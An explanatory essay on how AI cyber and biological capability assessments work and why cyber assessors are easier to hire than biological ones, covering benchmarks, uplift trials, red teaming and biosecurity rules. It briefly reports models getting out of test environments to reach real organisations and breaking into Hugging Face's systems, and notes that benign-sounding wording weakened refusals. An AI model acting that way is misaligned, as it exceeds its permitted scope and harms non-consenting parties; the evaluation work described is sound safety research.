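# Why staffing differs between AI cyber and biological capability assessment

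## What AI capability assessments involve and who carries them out

Before releasing an advanced AI model, the company that built it usually tests whether the model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. These capability assessments are structured tests of what a model could enable a person to do, whether or not anyone has done it yet. Governments and outside organisations run them too. Companies cover cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same safety documents and under the same internal rules, but the two kinds of assessment use different experts, and one kind of expert is much easier to hire than the other.

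In 2026, Irregular, a commercial security lab, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, ten longer operations with many stages, and 226 challenges against real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every attempt at the simulated network attacks, completed nine of the ten long operations at least once, and solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor.

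A few months earlier, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a week. Three of its staff, all with PhDs and years of laboratory work on viruses or bacteria, spent about 22 hours in total questioning the models and reading the answers. They then gave a written opinion that the models mostly steered dangerous questions towards general discussion, that harmless-sounding wording sometimes weakened the refusals, and that the scientific reasoning was impressive. Comparing these two cases exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since SecureBio also ran automated tests that week and Irregular needs experts to write its challenges.

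Developers need such results to decide whether a model requires more safeguards, a decision they have committed to making. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes the usual sequence in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer names the severe risks, sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance), assesses its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one.

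OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical, which it defines in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to report its tests and safety decisions. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and execute a new kind of attack on such systems given only a stated goal. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology.

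### The main kinds of test

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. A harmless question might describe a student who puts a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) into bacteria and finds no colonies on the plate the next morning, then list possible causes for the model to choose from. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions of this type about laboratory work with viruses. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. In SecureBio's preferred version, a model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

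A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise that ends when the player retrieves a hidden string of characters, the flag. A beginner's version might be a practice website with the flag stored behind a badly written login form. The format comes from hacking competitions. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a progression from multiple-choice questions to competition-style challenges, which were harder but often unrealistic, and now to more complex tests of particular skills.

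A cyber range is a whole simulated network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one around a 32-step attack on a corporate network and another around a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It used both in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The model has to chain the steps together itself. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked features of a well-run real network, such as defenders who respond.

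Red teaming is open-ended probing by experts, who look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards without an answer key. SecureBio's three biologists red teamed GPT-5.5. In one benign exercise, they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a real study that had not yet been published.

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from the GPT-4 period, made that comparison a design principle. A harmless trial could ask two groups of students to write instructions for making bacteria glow green, and give only one group the model. If that group averaged 70 out of 100 and the other 55, the uplift would be 15 points. Anthropic ran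 two uplift trials in biology on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The method also suits cybersecurity. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) included it among the kinds of cyber test that robust assessment requires.

### One assessment, step by step

An assessment starts by describing who might attack, what they want, and where they would get stuck. Experts do nearly all of this work. Security specialists know which intrusions would cause serious damage and how much skill each takes, and biologists know which steps people fail at when they have only read about them. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, above all the tacit knowledge that people gain by doing a procedure themselves. To prepare for its Critical threshold in biology, the company brought 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists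 together for two days. OpenAI lists its catastrophic cyber scenarios in the Astra card, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. But it withholds its biological scenarios as information hazards (true information whose spread could help someone cause harm) and has shown those for the High level only to selected outsiders.

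Someone then has to write the tasks. In cybersecurity, much of the raw material is public. ExploitGym, one of the tests OpenAI used, has 869 challenges built from known software flaws, each with source code, a description of the flaw and a target to attack. A competent software engineer could probably assemble a good part of such a set, with a security expert to check that the flaws are exploitable and rank them by difficulty. Private challenges take more expertise to write. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* uses small tasks, written by specialists, that each test one skill. The firm keeps them secret so that models are less likely to have memorised the answers.

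Biology has less existing test material to collect than cybersecurity. For its TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out procedures they had personally used in the lab, introduce a realistic mistake, and describe the failed result. After review by other experts, this produced 52 procedures and 156 questions. OpenAI wanted procedures that are not available online, so an engineer could not have written the questions from existing sources. SecureBio also has to combine several tests to cover a route to an attack, because it designs each one to measure a single capability (Cai, 2025, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*).

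Ordinary engineers build the environment in which a model works, and their mistakes matter too. Irregular admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers gave a simulated company an invented name that turned out to match a real internet domain, and that not every run stayed inside the simulation.

Experts also have to keep writing new tasks because tests become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same rapid saturation in most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. With Astra, OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag set and said it might retire two of its four High-level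 biology tests.

Assessors next need a model with reduced safeguards. A released model refuses many dangerous questions, so an assessor who marks refusals as wrong answers will underestimate what it knows. On a 60-question test of tacit biological knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI uses the expert score of 80% as its warning line, so the scoring method determined whether Astra crossed it. A developer can switch off the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. It can also supply a version without trained-in refusals, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree" or "helpful-only". SecureBio received both sorts, along with fully safeguarded versions, for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had their cyber safeguards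 off. The developer's engineers do this work, which requires no expertise in hacking or biology, and outside assessors depend on the developer's cooperation.

Assessors then try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. Much of this is engineering, which includes writing better instructions, providing suitable software tools, and allowing more attempts and computing time. AISI found in its range tests that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, and did not level off, so a test on a small budget can understate a model's ability. When OpenAI set Astra to attack a web browser, it allowed the model up to 64 subordinate agents and forbade its own security experts to give hints. The experts supervised for safety and checked the result.

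Testing a model through open-ended conversation is harder to leave to engineers. Most skilled red teamers lack the background to judge whether a biological answer is harmful, and most biologists have no practice in getting round a model's defences. OpenAI described this problem in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* and, for the most sophisticated work, put red teamers and biologists in teams together.

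A model's score is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, the result of human experts on the same test. For biology tests, biologists take the test, and anyone competent can run the sessions. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI used small samples of 19 PhD scientists for another of its biology tests and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on chemical and biological tests without human scores. When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added them in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, the model outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

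Cyber assessors more often compare how long people and models take to finish a task. According to Digital Today, AISI said that a human expert could need about 12 hours for a task that GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes 22 seconds. In the Astra card, OpenAI mostly compares the model's cyber scores with its predecessor's. The lack of a human score matters less for cyber, because a working break-in to a real browser is meaningful without one, while a score of 56% on a virology test needs a human score for comparison.

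At first glance, the two fields seem to differ most in grading. In cyber assessments, a program can check whether a model has retrieved a flag. For ExploitGym, a second AI system also checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. But experts still have to interpret a success. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, and OpenAI's specialists then found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version.

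Programs can easily grade multiple-choice biology questions, but written answers need a marking scheme and someone, or something, to apply it. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* introduced an automated grader because expert marking is often slow and expensive. In red teaming, the person who questions the model also judges its answers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of two pandemic scientists who tried to get new biological threats from a railfree model in a secure setting. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known ideas into novel ones. OpenAI published this conclusion but withheld the details, which it thought could be dangerous.

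Last, the developer decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The evidence alone rarely settles this. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target (one with all its modern defences in place). But OpenAI's own experts had watched the model defeat a hardened operating system, and the company concluded that Astra was Critical. Two months earlier, OpenAI had rated the GPT-5.6 model family High in both domains (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

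In biology, OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution after three of four tests came out above their warning lines. It now uses four tests at the Critical level. It set the lines for three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls those lines preliminary. Anthropic once tightened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model would help people with a basic science education, which is a weaker finding than showing that it would. Anthropic wrote that the decision on a later model, Mythos 5, was "a much less clear judgment" than before. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of that model's successor, found that Anthropic based most of its conclusion on what human red teamers had failed to get from the model. An engineer can produce the test scores, but decisions like these also need someone who can judge how much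 the scores show.

### Who carries them out

Developers' own teams, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, carry out a large share of AI capability assessments. They have the earliest access to the model and the most control over it, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

Anyone outside a company who tests its model is an external evaluator. Some are commercial contractors, such as Irregular in cyber. Contractors also work in biology, where Reed and colleagues list tests by Gryphon Scientific, Deloitte and Faculty.ai that appear in the developers' documents.

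Nonprofits such as SecureBio assess models as part of a public mission. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other engagements. It discloses which engagements are paid and refuses any funding that depends on the findings.

Government institutes answer to ministers, not customers. Britain set up AISI in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 advanced systems across cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

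Developers and governments therefore have a choice of assessors in both domains, but the supply of qualified people differs. That supply affects which parts of an assessment they buy from outside, how much money, time and scarce staff the work takes, and how far anyone should trust the result.

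## Where cyber assessors come from

In most countries, breaking into someone else's computer is a crime unless the owner has given permission. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 both criminalise unauthorised access. Companies can therefore pay people to attack their own systems, and many have done so for decades. AI developers who want expert hackers can recruit from this existing trade, although some of the skills they need are far more common in it than others.

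### A legal trade in break-ins

The US military had teams attacking its own computers by the early 1970s. In the commercial version, called penetration testing, a client authorises and pays testers to try to break into its computer systems to find weaknesses. Before the work starts, the client signs a document that lists the systems the testers may attack, the dates, and the methods they may not use. A hospital that wants to know whether a stranger could reach its patient records might let two testers attack its website and staff email for a fortnight, but forbid them to touch any medical equipment. The testers would then give the hospital a report ranking the weaknesses they found. A mock attack used to cost about $30,000 and take two weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

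The permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. In 2019, police in Iowa found two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night and arrested them. The state's court administration had hired them, but county officials argued that the state had no authority over a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following January.

AI developers seldom have this problem, because the assessor usually owns the target, such as a simulated network, and needs no one else's consent to let a model attack it. The problem returns if the model gets out of the test environment. In 2026, models in several of Irregular's tests reached real organisations that had not consented. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the companies involved whether police had contacted them about possible computer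 misuse offences, and none answered.

Regulation sustains demand for penetration tests. The payment card industry's security standard requires many companies that handle card data to commission one every year. Since 2014 the Bank of England has run the CBEST scheme, in which testers use the methods of known attackers against major financial firms. Since January 2025 EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo a similar test at least every three years. Banks have to buy these tests even in years when nobody has attacked them, so testing companies can more easily keep specialists on permanent staff.

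Bug bounties extend the permission to strangers. A company publishes rules about what people may attack and pays anyone who follows them and reports a real flaw. Netscape, which made an early web browser, ran such a programme in 1995. When the US Department of Defense tried the idea in 2016, about 1,400 people signed up, about 250 submitted reports, and the department accepted 138 flaws as genuine and new. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, said in 2025 that it had paid $81 million in a year.

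A buyer also needs to tell good hackers from bad ones, and the industry has made that fairly easy. Candidates for the OSCP, a well-known certificate, get just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another day to write a report. CREST, a nonprofit founded in Britain, certifies individual testers and vets the companies that employ them. Hacking competitions publish their rankings. Because a candidate either gets into a machine or doesn't, a manager who could not recognise a good exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can still ask for a certificate or look up a score.

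These credentials are limited, though, because examiners plant the flaws in the exam machines and mostly choose known types. A pass shows competence and persistence, but it is weak evidence that someone could find a flaw nobody knew about.

### How many people there are

The usual figures for the security workforce are very large, but most of the people counted do not attack systems. ISC2, the main professional body for the field, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and that employers needed another 4.8 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need*. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 professionals for its next study but left out the estimate of missing workers, because respondents kept stressing particular skills over numbers of staff, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps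 Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds*.

Official US statistics are narrower but have the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* puts the occupation at 192,900 jobs in 2025 and projects 233,400 by 2035. The listed duties are mostly defensive, such as watching networks for breaches, maintaining firewalls, writing reports and planning disaster recovery. Checking systems for vulnerabilities is one of many duties on the list.

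US employment statistics have no separate figure for penetration testers. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* instead gives the figure for "Computer Occupations, All Other", a catch-all category with 472,000 jobs in 2024. Penetration testers are almost certainly a small fraction of the security workforce, so the 5.5 million figure greatly overstates the supply of potential AI assessors.

The job market has also weakened. The staffing firm CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US security job postings in the first nine months of 2026. A year earlier the same period had brought 320,210, so the number fell by 26.4%. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reported an especially large drop in postings for leadership roles. Postings measure what employers advertise, not how many people are available, and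 the total covers every kind of security work. Still, a fall this large probably makes it easier for an AI developer to hire a competent generalist.

### How Irregular turned hacking skill into AI testing

Irregular is the clearest case of this expertise moving into AI. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who met in the debating club at Tel Aviv University, founded the company as Pattern Labs in 2023. Neither had made a career in penetration testing. Lahav had served in Unit 81, a technology unit of Israeli military intelligence, and later worked as an AI researcher at IBM. Nevo had spent 12 years in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, and then led a team at Google that used AI to detect and predict wildfires. Both had military training and experience of AI research, a combination much rarer than a hacking certificate.

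According to CTech's *We're aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike* (2026), the founders found their first work for AI developers through their contacts. They asked the companies which security problems they could not solve and offered to work on them for free. Nevo recalled that in those meetings he and Lahav were often the only people with a deep understanding of advanced attacks. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, even the leading AI companies had few such people in 2023, although they could hire from the whole security industry.

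Irregular's founders told CTech that they had signed several seven-figure deals in 2025 and had become profitable "almost by accident". The company took its present name that September and announced $80 million in funding. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* describes two rounds a few weeks apart, the first of $30 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and the second of about $50 million from Sequoia, Redpoint Ventures and others. Irregular had 25 employees at the time and 50 a year later, when Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that it was raising more money from investors led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. That round was not final, and the company did not comment.

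Nearly all of these business figures come from the founders or from unnamed sources. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* gives annual revenue only as "millions", which Kovacs calls a claim in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. The accounts also differ on when OpenAI became a client. In 2025 the founders told Calcalist that they had revenue from OpenAI, but in 2026 Nevo spoke to Globes as if OpenAI had become a client during the past year. The working relationships are better documented. Irregular notes that OpenAI cited its evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and lists the British government as a partner in vetting models' cyber abilities.

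Investors were paying for more than tests of a few AI companies' models. Sequoia's *Partnering with Irregular* says that most businesses have only begun to adopt AI, and presents Irregular's current work as preparation for protecting them. The founders compare themselves with Check Point, an Israeli company that grew large by selling firewalls. The prospect of this wider market lets a company raise tens of millions of dollars and hire specialist assessors before AI developers alone would have paid for them.

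Irregular also had to judge how hard each task was, because an AI developer wants to know how good a hacker its model is. Ordinary penetration testers don't have this problem, since their clients want to know how to get into one network. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a method for scoring difficulty. An expert who already knows the solution rates a challenge from 0 to 10 on each of four things: how hard the code is to read, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard it is to exploit, and how much special knowledge the task takes. A formula then combines the ratings into a score close to the highest of them. A short program with an obvious purpose would therefore still get a high score if the only way in was an obscure mistake in its cryptography.

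Irregular ties the scores to levels of human skill. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve challenges scored below 4, an experienced researcher those below 7, and an expert those below 9. Challenges scored from 9 to 10 usually require the very best researchers. The company wanted to score challenges by judgement because asking people to attempt every new one would cost too much.

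To check the method, Irregular compared its scores for 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian student-run competition with 2,073 registered teams, with the competition results. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and about 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it (both on a logarithmic scale). This is decent evidence, though the sample is small. Irregular also needed few resources for the check, because the organisers had already persuaded thousands of people to attempt the challenges and were willing to share their statistics.

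By September 2025, Anthropic was using SOLVE to vet cyber risks in Claude 4, and the British government was using it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). SOLVE covered only finding and exploiting flaws in code, but a real operation takes more. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds the abilities to gather intelligence, avoid detection, deceive people, and plan the whole operation.

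The newer system scores an operation step by step. Difficulty rises roughly exponentially with each point, so the hardest part of a step accounts for most of its score. If writing the exploit rates 3.0 and avoiding detection rates 1.9, the step scores ln(e^3.0 + e^1.9 − 1), or about 3.2. If both rate 3.0, it scores 3.7. Irregular combines the steps with the same kind of formula and adds up to two points for planning and coordinating the operation. As a demonstration, Irregular scored a ten-step exercise modelled on APT29, a hacking group that many governments attribute to Russian intelligence. No step scored above 3.4, which is within a newcomer's range, but the whole operation scored 5.4, which requires an experienced researcher.

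### Other companies that test models

Established contractors can also build such tests. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government, had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that all but one got in and that four gained full control of the network's central system of accounts and permissions. The testers scored the models from the network's own logs, so a model could not gain points by falsely claiming success. In the same report, the company urges the United States to speed up its work on offensive AI, a policy that would probably benefit a defence contractor.

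Start-ups are arriving as well. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, describes Alice, which red teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere and has raised $140 million. More of the money is going to companies that use AI to attack their customers' systems before criminals do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation*, covers one of them, and Fortune describes another, called A, which started with $37 million. Engineers at these companies spend their days getting models to hack as well as possible, which is a large part of an AI assessor's work, although the companies are not testing what a model could do for a criminal.

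### Where the supply runs short

Many hackers can break into a badly maintained website, but few have the highest level of skill. The competition Irregular used for its check gives some idea of how the skill is spread. Of the 2,073 registered teams, 1,424 solved at least one challenge. Only a few teams solved some of the harder ones, and one of the 16 challenges Irregular studied went unsolved. The challenges had known solutions and were designed for people to finish in a weekend.

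Finding a new flaw in well-defended software is harder still, and prices reflect that. In 2025 Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million for a chain of flaws like those spyware companies use. Someone who can earn such sums has little reason to write test questions at an ordinary consultant's rate. AI is starting to change this. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Mythos has exposed thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. But developers still want human experts to confirm what a model has found.

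Industrial systems are a separate speciality. To seriously disrupt a water treatment plant, an attacker has to understand both the software and the pumps and valves it controls. The equipment is expensive and often proprietary, and nobody can learn by experimenting on a plant that is supplying a city. People can practise web hacking at home for almost nothing, which is one reason there are so many web hackers.

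Secrecy reduces the supply further. Many people with direct experience of the most advanced attacks gained it in intelligence agencies or the armed forces, and they are still legally bound to secrecy after they leave. They can bring their general skill to a new employer, as Irregular's founders did, but they cannot write a test that copies a classified operation. Irregular chose the abilities in SOLVE+ by reviewing documented attacks, and it based its APT29 example on publicly reported methods. Cyber assessors face some of the same restrictions as people who work on biological weapons, although they have far more public material to work from.

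The shortage is worst for the highest capability thresholds. SOLVE cannot be used to rate a challenge that requires a flaw unknown to the judge, because the judge has to know what the solver needs to find. Yet OpenAI's definition of Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Assessing that level therefore requires someone who can judge the quality of a new attack without relying on a scoring sheet. Irregular also concedes that experts may score the same challenge differently, and that a task that is hard for a person may not be equally hard for a model.

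Even a skilled penetration tester may not know how to test a language model. A penetration tester needs only one way into a network to write a report, but an AI assessor has to find out how often the model succeeds, whether it reproduced the answer from its training data, and whether it would have done better with different tools or more computing time. These are questions about experimental design and machine learning. OpenAI divided the work along these lines after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the key findings of its investigation, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, on a separate assessment of how the models had behaved.

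Few people are trained in both security and AI, and the profession is still defining the combined job. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS Institute, 2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in which 60% of organisations said their security teams lacked the right skills, with AI at the top of the list. In October 2026, ISC2 set up a coalition to map future careers in AI security, according to *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026).

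The result is a large trade with a small group of AI specialists. Irregular has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a staff of about 50, some of whom presumably do no hacking. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) credits Irregular's platform with saving AI companies from needing hundreds of security staff to test models by hand. This is a newspaper's description, not a measurement, but it fits how the company works. A few specialists design a test once, and software can then run it on every new model. If demand grows, Irregular can train more people from the ordinary security workforce to help those specialists.

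## Where biological assessors come from

Biology has no equivalent of the penetration tester, because nobody can authorise a practice attack with a biological weapon. The owner of a computer network can consent to a break-in and can usually restore the machines afterwards, but nobody can consent for everyone who might catch a disease. An AI developer testing its model's biological abilities therefore has no such profession to recruit from, and has to assemble the expertise from laboratories, government programmes and a few small organisations.

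### Why there is no trade in biological attacks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. It permits work with dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. Member states must also apply the ban to people on their territory, and in the United States anyone who knowingly develops a biological weapon can go to prison for life.

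The treaty does not stop anyone from testing an AI model, so a virologist may ask a model how to rescue a failed experiment, or watch students attempt harmless laboratory work with its help. But the ban abolished the jobs in which people would have learned how a weapons programme works. The US programme employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, and President Nixon ended it in 1969. Someone who joined at 22 in its last year would be 79 now. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme into the early 1990s, so some of its scientists are younger, but few of them are available to an American AI company.

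Most of the relevant experience today is in defensive work. Government scientists study how an agent would behave so that they can design detectors and treatments. Researchers in high-containment laboratories handle the organisms, and intelligence analysts follow what other countries are doing. Rocco Casagrande, who founded the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, had a rarer background as a United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq before the war. According to CSIS, he led the UN's biological analysis laboratories there.

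Even these people have little evidence to learn from. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, held in March 2026. Participants said that armies and terrorists have almost never used biological weapons, and that tests don't adequately simulate real use. One participant counted only one successful attack by an apocalyptic group, in Oregon in 1984. A cybersecurity consultant, by contrast, can study thousands of recent break-ins.

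Some biological defences do have an owner who can agree to a mock attack. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive, and outsiders have probed that screening. In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that screening software missed, then helped to patch the software. These probes are close to penetration testing, but they show only whether someone could place an order, which is one step in a much longer process.

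Biodefence also has few private customers. A bank that is hacked loses its own money, but no single company bears most of the cost of a pandemic, so governments are the main buyers. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the workshop's participants agreed that private companies in the United States had struggled to make biodefence a viable business.

### Rules that limit the supply

Four things restrict who can gain the relevant knowledge or use it in an assessment. They exclude different people, and the one for which the best statistics exist is probably not the most restrictive.

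#### Registration and background checks

Any US institution that wants to keep or use certain dangerous organisms and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. Its list includes Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, along with diseases of livestock and crops. According to the program's report for 2024, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people had approval to work with listed agents at the end of that year. The program had 8,599 active approvals a year earlier.

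Each person has to pass an FBI records check, which is valid for three years. In 2024 the check led to 4,210 approvals and only 18 refusals. The most common reason for refusal was that the applicant was in the country unlawfully.

Registering an institution is much harder. The applicant has to describe the planned work and the rooms, list everyone who will have access, and pass an inspection. Of the 15 new applications that the programme reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019. The programme approved seven of the 15. Most registered institutions are universities or government bodies, and only 17% are commercial. Eight have laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, and none of them is a company.

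An AI-testing start-up therefore can't easily give its staff this experience and has to hire people who gained it elsewhere. The rule limits how many people have done the work that the test questions are about. It doesn't stop anyone from writing those questions or judging answers, since neither involves touching a pathogen.

The figure of 8,902 is a rough guide at best. It includes people who work only on plant or animal diseases, and it leaves out retirees and virologists who study unlisted viruses such as HIV. The United States has about 22 times as many information security analysts, though few of them could assess an AI model either.

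#### Security clearances

Most of what governments know about foreign weapons programmes is classified. In the United States, reading it normally requires citizenship, a job that needs access, and a background investigation that can take months. These requirements exclude most university virologists, nearly all foreign researchers and most employees of AI companies. About four million Americans held a clearance in the late 2010s, but microbiologists can only be a small fraction of them.

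A clearance also restricts what its holder can share. A cleared expert who finds a model's answer alarming for a classified reason can't explain why to an uncleared colleague at the AI company, or put the classified fact into a test that the company will run. Some participants at the Livermore workshop wanted the US government to publish more about biological weapons, but others warned that deciding what was safe to release would take significant work.

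Anthropic worked around the same problem with nuclear weapons. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons, written at a classification level the company's staff could receive. Copying this arrangement in biology would be harder because no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, 2026).

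#### Export rules

US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If someone in the United States explains a controlled technique to a foreign colleague, the law can treat the conversation as an export to the colleague's country, which may require a licence. The controls apply to unpublished know-how for producing certain pathogens and toxins. CSIS counts about 150 agents and toxins on the export-control and select-agent lists combined. Published information and research intended for publication are exempt, and permanent residents count as Americans under these rules.

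Scientists on temporary visas are the most affected. They make up roughly half of the postdoctoral researchers at US universities, and because postdocs do much of the daily laboratory work, many of these scientists have recent practical skills. They can still take a test based on published science, but an assessor would have to be careful about including them in a discussion of unpublished production methods. AI companies employ people from many countries, so an American expert may also have to check who at the company can hear the results.

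#### The habit of not publishing

People who work on biological threats avoid publishing information hazards even where publication is legal. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) gave US senators only a high-level summary of his firm's work for AI developers. SecureBio has published a paper on its virology test but keeps several other tests private, including one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology.

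Newcomers suffer most from this caution. A young hacker can learn from published exploits, enter a competition and show an employer their ranking, but a young biologist who posted a clever analysis of how to make a virus more dangerous would probably harm their career and might endanger other people. Without a public record of biologists' skill, employers have to rely on degrees, past jobs and the word of people they already trust.

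In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought together more than 50 experts to discuss AI and biology. Several suggested publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details with selected people through protected channels, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). This would help assessors the field already trusts more than it would help capable strangers, because someone still has to decide who gets access.

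### Four layers of expertise

An AI developer needs more specific expertise than the word "biologist" suggests. Suppose a model advises a student whose harmless laboratory virus will not grow. Someone with general training in biology can tell whether the advice makes sense, but a virologist who has grown similar viruses can tell whether it would work. To judge whether the same help would matter to an attacker, the developer needs someone who knows what has held up real attempts. Someone who understands AI models also has to check whether the model gave a good answer only by chance.

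People with general laboratory biology skills are plentiful. US universities award roughly 8,000 to 9,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, which is about the total number of people in the country approved to handle listed pathogens. People with less training are even easier to find. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a recruitment drive for non-experts in all four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking each person's background, the researchers had 527 usable teams.

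Hands-on virology is narrower, partly because the skill depends on the virus. One of Casagrande's staff had been a postdoc in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, so they could judge the model's advice on common problems with that virus. They found it as good as a postdoc's. A specialist in plant viruses could not have judged it as confidently.

Published studies tend to use small groups of these specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 17 virology experts, along with 30 biosecurity experts and 30 people with strong forecasting records. There are thousands of virologists in the world, and an AI developer with money and a few weeks could probably find a few dozen. A sample of 17 doesn't prove that virologists are scarce, since the researchers may not have needed more.

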